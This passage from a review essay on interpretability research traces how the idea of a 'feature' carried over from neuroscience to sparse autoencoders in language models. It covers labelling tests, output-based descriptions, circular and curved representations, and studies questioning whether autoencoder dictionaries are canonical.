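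One feature in a fully random network is active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. A random network can produce such a feature because a given word always enters it as the same list of numbers, and random weights scramble the list without erasing it. The control removed that regularity, and its scores collapsed. Heap and colleagues do not establish the precise mechanism.

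A simple measure did separate the networks. Let *p* be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word *w* in its strongest examples. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log_2 p_w$$

A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, entropy was lower and did not rise. Some features in the trained model had both high entropy and a good score, so one description covered many different words.

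In the random network, "active on the word Stark" accurately describes a direction, and under the broadest definitions that direction is a feature. But training did not produce it, and the network does nothing sensible with it. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the parts a model computes with, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

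Chen also found a problem in how researchers build the tests. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results for a set of GPT-2 features. Most of its positive examples are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation exactly in the middle. For 500 random features, Chen ignored the label and simply answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. This rule had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels and 0.5 for chance. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed some of them. When the marks on the negative examples were placed at random, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models'.

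The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, and Chen did not show that it changes which features rank as most interpretable. On excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial scoring model still reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels, compared with 0.013 when given shuffled ones. So labels do contain information about features, but a score means little until someone compares it with the score a rule can achieve without labels.

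### What a feature does to the output

All these tests concern the input. Lehky and Sejnowski had argued in 1988 that a unit's function also depends on the later units it acts on. The main repair to automatic labelling follows the same reasoning and takes a feature's effect on the output into account. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mostly in sentences about competition in business and finance. When the feature is amplified, the model writes about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is an adequate label alone, because the feature seems to make the word "war" more likely in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

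They propose two ways to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first uses the model's weights and takes less computation. A language model chooses its next word by comparing its final activations with a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and this method compares the feature's direction with the same lists. Apart from a rescaling step, a word's score is the sum of the products of matching entries. In an invented example, if the direction is (2, 1) and the lists are (1, 1) for "war", (0, 1) for "price" and (−1, 0) for "peace", the scores are 3, 1 and −2, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". This method ignores everything that the later layers do, which probably explains why it works worse for features in early layers. The second method sets the feature to a high value, runs the model on 32 random pieces of text, and lists the words whose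 scores change most.

Each description was tested on three sets of texts, one generated with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from the main stream of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly succeeded about 49 per cent of the time, and those from the two output methods about 56 and 55 per cent. The input-based descriptions were better at predicting what activates a feature, and combinations of both kinds did best on both tests.

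Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, counting only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 per cent of cases and differed in the rest. The output description was more general in 23 per cent, the two complemented each other in another 23 per cent, and they had no clear relation in 13 per cent.

Output descriptions can also reveal features that the strongest stimulus misses. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their collection of texts activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using words from the output descriptions, and activated 62 per cent of the dead features they tried in the main stream, but only 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. Often a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of these features had seemed dead only because the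 collection lacked text that would activate them.

Barez and colleagues include influence on the model's output in the definition. In their example, a unit for "blue" should be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The physiologists who spoke of "edge detectors" had evidence only of selective activity. Barez and colleagues also say a concept need not have a natural human description, but they then use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which makes the observer's understanding a condition again.

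Changing a feature's activation gives stronger evidence than observing it. Joshi and colleagues describe three levels of causal evidence, and a label that predicts activations is on the lowest because it shows only a correlation. An experiment that changes the activation reaches the second level, but it supports only the claim that this change has this effect on the prompts tested. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the code-error feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the program were correct. Both results fit the labels strikingly well, even though the labels came only from inputs and the bridge feature had been inactive in its prompt before the change. But in normal use, a feature of this kind is never negative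 and never reaches ten times its maximum. Such experiments show what a feature can do when it is set to abnormal values, and its ordinary role may be smaller or different.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature's inputs explain it and how well its effects do. For example, one feature makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Someone who labels features only by their strongest inputs would probably discard it as uninterpretable.

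### Images made for one neuron

While interpretability researchers were criticizing reliance on the strongest stimulus, physiologists were adopting activation maximization, the method used to find that stimulus in image networks. In 2019 Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues applied it to a network model of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, and Ding's group later built on their procedure.

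According to textbooks, such a cell responds most strongly to a Gabor patch, a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Many of the computed images instead had corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and they excited the neurons more than the best-fitting Gabor patches did. Hubel and Wiesel's results with slits and bars came from cats, and the optimal images seem to differ from stripes more in mice than in primates.

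Stripes and edges do much worse further along the primate visual pathway. Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a model to compute images for recording sites in area V4 of macaques. The sites responded on average about 40 per cent more strongly to these images than to natural photographs. Most of the images look like abstract textures and are hard to name. In the same year, Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues worked without a model of the neuron. They used the responses of cells in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, where Gross had found the hand cell, to guide a search through images from a generative network. Some of the resulting images contained parts resembling faces, mixed with shapes and colours that nobody would have thought to test. In 2023, Konstantin Willeke and colleagues extended the search for such images to more than 1,200 neurons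 in V4. The images that drove these neurons most strongly included textures, shapes and eye-like forms.

These searches answer part of Mollon's objection, because the experimenter no longer has to think of the stimulus. They do not make it easier to name the feature. A picture can excite a cell more than any photograph does without showing which of the picture's many properties matter, so Ding's group went on to compute 20 different images for each neuron. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo only partly succeeded in finding images that excite one V4 site while keeping its neighbours quiet. The best image for one site often excites others too, so the rest of the brain could not identify the image from that site alone.

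A neuron's best image can also change. In 2022 Katrin Franke and colleagues reported that when a mouse becomes active, its pupils widen, and within seconds cells in its visual cortex shift their colour preference towards ultraviolet. The wider pupils let in more light, which switches the retina from one kind of receptor to another. A physiologist who recorded only from resting mice would compute best images with the wrong colours for running mice. Similarly, someone who tested unit 221 only on Quora would have named it after songs.

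## Is a feature still one carrier with one number? Evidence from 2021 to 2026

Someone who names unit 221 after songs assumes that the sentences that activate it most strongly are typical. They also assume that one unit carries the feature, that its activation measures how strongly the feature is present, and that another researcher who listed the model's features from scratch would find the same feature. Physiologists made similar assumptions about cells. Since 2021, researchers have tested the last three assumptions on language models.

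### From neurons to learned directions

A sparse autoencoder still gives each feature a carrier, but training chooses the carrier. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each token, the model's activations form a long list of numbers, *x*. An encoder computes one activation per feature, as an ordinary unit would, and a decoder uses those activations to rebuild *x*:

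$$f_i=\max(0,\ w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here *d* is the direction that belongs to a feature, and *c* is a constant. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a charge for activity, and the researcher sets its size, λ.

A diagonal edge gives the two edge filters activations of (2, 2). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), an autoencoder can copy this exactly using two activations of 2, for a sparsity penalty of 4λ. If it also has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one activation of 2.83, and the penalty falls to 2.83λ. If diagonal edges are common, training will tend to give them their own direction, even though neither filter responds only to diagonal edges. The penalty also makes the activation slightly lower than the value that gives the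 best copy, here by λ/2. A feature's activation therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

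The activations they studied are a running total to which every earlier layer adds its output, so a learned feature might merely duplicate a neuron in one of those layers. To check, they correlated each of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation in the feature's activation. They then had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and scored the labels by simulation. The features scored significantly higher on average. When they inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

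Automatic scores of this kind can be high even for a random network. Here, though, the features and neurons came from the same trained model, so comparing them supports the claim that learned directions are easier to name than neurons. The comparison does not show that the model computes with these directions, and the dictionary leaves up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained.

### Few active elements, from Barlow to Claude

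The two terms of the objective closely match Barlow's second dogma, which combined a complete representation with few active neurons. Olshausen and Field expressed a similar idea mathematically in their 1996 model. They described each patch of a natural scene as a weighted sum of small learned pictures, and penalised both the error in the sum and the amount of activity among the weights. The penalty on activity helps to explain why the model learned localised filters like those of simple cells. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance without favouring sparse activity, and produces patterns that spread across the whole patch.

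Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to this work, but there are two differences. Olshausen and Field searched for the best weights separately for each image patch, whereas an autoencoder's encoder computes them in one step, which makes it practical for billions of tokens. The data also changed, from photographs to the activations of a language model. The autoencoder therefore finds regularities in the model's responses to text, some of which may come from the text rather than from anything the model does with it.

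Barlow's claim that brains use sparse activity was a hypothesis that recordings could have shown to be false. An autoencoder, however, is trained to produce sparse activity, so having fewer than 300 features active at once is no evidence that Claude itself uses a sparse code.

Hardly anyone now expects each of a language model's own neurons to have one meaning, but researchers have carried the single-neuron doctrine over to directions that a second network, the autoencoder, finds in the model. Templeton and colleagues define features as the units of the autoencoder's middle layer. Each unit has its own input weights and its own effect on the copy, and many have a label about as complex as a word or short phrase, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". This fits Barlow's fourth dogma well, in which a small selection of elements is active and each stands for the kind of thing a word names.

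The move weakens the claim that a feature has only one carrier. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal. A successful experiment with one direction cannot rule out the others. Researchers still count each direction in a dictionary as one feature, but they no longer assume that a concept has just one carrier in the model.

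### Weekdays on a circle

If a single direction carries a feature, one number gives its state. Days of the week fit this badly. Numbered from 1 to 7, Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, each day is one step of 51.4° from the next, and its position takes two numbers:

$$\text{day } k \;\mapsto\; \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

With Monday at *k* = 0, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first number alone cannot distinguish the two days, just as one edge filter cannot determine an angle.

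In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features of this kind. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and call it irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes splits the list into simpler parts. A list splits if its parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be, or if they are never active together, like separate numbers for each breed of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, since knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

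Engels and colleagues began their search with sparse autoencoders. The penalty on activity discourages an autoencoder from describing a circle with two axes, for the same reason that it favours a separate direction for diagonal edges, so the autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many similar directions. The researchers grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored how hard the result was to split. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. All three looked like circles with the dates in order.

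To find out whether models use the circles, they posed questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did about as well as guessing, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

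This is good evidence that the plane of the circle encodes the day of the week, but weaker evidence about how the models do the arithmetic. A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reports that Llama reasons about such cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few other interpretable features of this kind. Either most features are one-dimensional or the method misses many that are not.

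### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. Suppose lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would bring the total to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and run over. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track the character count itself.

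When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the curve's variance. A linear regression alone would have suggested that one number is enough, the activation along a single direction, because it predicts the count from the activations after an early layer with an R² of 0.985. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much of the space.

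Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features in a learned dictionary that together cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the character count rises. Usually two or three features are active at once, and the ten can reconstruct the whole curve quite closely. They compare these features to the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

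Two experiments link the curve to the model's behaviour. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions substantially worse only when the next token was a line break. Within that subspace alone, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. To compare the count with the line width, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for one so that it lines up with the curve for the other at a certain offset.

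The count can therefore be described either as ten features active to different degrees or as a point moving along one curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat these descriptions as equivalent, and call the extra pieces in the first a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but they could draw it only because they already knew which quantity to look for, while the search that found the ten features did not require that knowledge. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, and adds that automatic labels often miss what these features do in counting. That is understandable, since the strongest examples for a feature that peaks at 45 characters need not share any words or subject.

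### Seven spokes

Researchers fitted the circle to seven points, one for each weekday. The positions between Monday and Tuesday might represent times such as late on Monday, or they might represent nothing. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they represent times. In Mistral, "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences with 22 clock times on each of the seven days. The time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.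 A move of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

They also moved an activation around the circle at constant speed in an early layer and measured the effect near the output. The response changed little near each weekday and much more between weekdays, so it rose in steps. They then took excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations to remove the effect of context. The resulting activations fell into seven clusters, consistent with the steps.

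These results make it unlikely that the gaps between weekdays carry intermediate values, at least of time. They don't count against the two-dimensional arrangement, and they may not apply to other curves. There are only seven weekdays, each with its own word, and Gupta and colleagues found that these separate words cause part of the step pattern. By contrast, a line can have any of 150 lengths, and the model's estimate of the length is noisy. Colour would be a fairer test because it varies continuously, but Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work.

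### What the number measures

On a circle, the angle represents the day of the week, and the radius, the distance from the centre, isn't needed to identify it. Engels and colleagues call the radius "intensity". Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing what it measures, by writing sentences that divided confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varying the balance.

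The activations stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest weekday, however the confidence was divided between the two days. If the model had represented uncertainty by mixing them, an even split between days two apart would have been a full day from each. But the radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller for an even split than for a sentence that indicated a single day.

This looks like Barlow's reading of the firing rate as certainty. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the character count similarly, taking the position on the curve as the estimate and the distance from the origin as the model's confidence in it. But the weekday evidence is a correlation, because Gupta and colleagues changed the wording and measured the radius without also changing the radius to see whether the model became less sure. Context also stretches and shrinks the whole circle, so a small radius can have causes other than uncertainty.

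In other cases, the number can be read as an amount. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* defines a feature's activation as a measure of "how strongly or to what extent" a pattern is present, which is close to what Lettvin's group meant by how much of a quality a stimulus has. The activation of a single feature on the counting curve rises as the line grows, peaks, and falls again. A half-strength response could therefore mean that the line is shorter or longer than the feature's preferred length, and researchers need the neighbouring features' activations to tell which. This number is neither an amount nor a certainty. Researchers have to establish what the number means for each feature, because a dictionary that reports one number per direction does not include that information.

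Definitions have changed to make room for these cases. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for geometric structures that may be curved surfaces as well as directions, and their survey treats the claim that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Joshi and colleagues use the word for subspaces with any number of dimensions. However, standard sparse autoencoders still return one non-negative number for each direction, and work such as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* still starts from features that are directions.

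### Einstein in six pieces

Physiologists cataloguing feature detectors assumed that the detectors were there to be found. Sparse autoencoders raised a similar hope, that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) divided this hope into three requirements. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete, and atomic (none of its features would break down into smaller ones).

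To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They sorted the features by cosine similarity to their closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, where 1 means the two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding features that scored below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller dictionary's copies of the layer's activations, so these features carried information it had missed. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 of them relative to the one with 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding features with higher scores tended to make the copies worse, because the same information was then included twice. Those features had to replace their counterparts instead.

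To test whether features are atomic, a second autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It represented each one as a sum of about four directions from a smaller set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

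The penalty on active features explains why such compounds appear. Suppose a network is given pictures that each show one circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every picture, but each picture needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each picture needs only one. A large dictionary has room for all nine, and using them reduces the penalty. This also avoids Mollon's problem of which colour belongs to which car, since a "blue square" feature binds colour to shape, but it requires a separate feature for every combination.

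The test of completeness is convincing for small dictionaries, which we would expect to miss things. The evidence that features are not atomic is more mixed. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may include more than the parts it found. Even a tidy breakdown does not show that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task.

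### The same data with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders of the same size on the same text in the same order. They changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights, so a difference in dictionary size could not explain any disagreement within a pair. They then paired up the features to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

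| Model | Features in each dictionary | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on Pythia with nine different random seeds, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had good labels, so a single run misses features that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that a model truly uses.

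Part of the disagreement comes from the method. These autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Autoencoders that instead penalize activity, like Templeton's, agreed more from seed to seed, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of that kind found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that older forms of dictionary learning often recover the same dictionary from run to run, in theory and in practice. Disagreement between autoencoders therefore does not prove that there is no definite set of features to find.

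Agreement would not settle the question either. Joshi and colleagues classify what an autoencoder provides as a sparse description that reproduces the training data well. Claiming that this description is the only one, or the one the model uses, requires separate evidence. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, notes more generally that when a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, infinitely many dictionaries can be equally accurate and equally sparse.

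### The case for a fixed set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg published the most developed reply, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, in October 2026. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of a few directions from some fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if the atoms also occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and any dictionary that describes them exactly with fewer features in total needs at least twice as many active at a time.

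The coloured shapes do not meet the condition about combinations, because no picture is both a circle and a square. The theorem therefore does not rule out the dictionary of nine compounds. For real text, the condition is plausible for many pairs of topics but implausible for others.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will approximately recover the most common ones in its training data, provided that it may use as many features per input as the true description needs. This would explain much of the disagreement between dictionaries, since different data make different atoms common. It also leads to predictions that could fail. They tested these on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

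- About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, at all five sizes.
- Dictionaries from different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. With principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.
- Broad features that disappeared as dictionaries grew, apparently split into narrower ones, sometimes returned in still larger dictionaries alongside the narrow ones.

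The last result is the most informative, because we wouldn't expect it if larger dictionaries only cut the same material into finer pieces. The first result covers a small share of the features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900, or 2 per cent of the number in the largest dictionary, and the result is little evidence about the other 98 per cent. Common patterns in text could also recur across dictionaries even if the model doesn't compute with them. The results are better evidence for a stable core of common features than for a complete list.

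*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result. For each feature, the researchers estimated how likely a similar one was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of spelling or form. But they were not just noise, because dictionaries trained from different seeds often divided the same low-dimensional subspace in different ways.

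This can happen in a plane, for example. Three directions 120° apart can describe any point in the plane using only non-negative activations. If all three are rotated by 60°, they still can, but no direction in the new set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the original set. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two dictionaries share no features, although they describe the same plane. Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from assigning one number to each feature where the model has a two-dimensional structure.

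Few researchers now treat a single dictionary as the list of a model's features. Researchers still disagree about whether a fixed list exists, and the answer may depend on what counts as a feature. For example, two dictionaries can recover the same plane in which a model represents weekdays but contain different numbers of weekday features.
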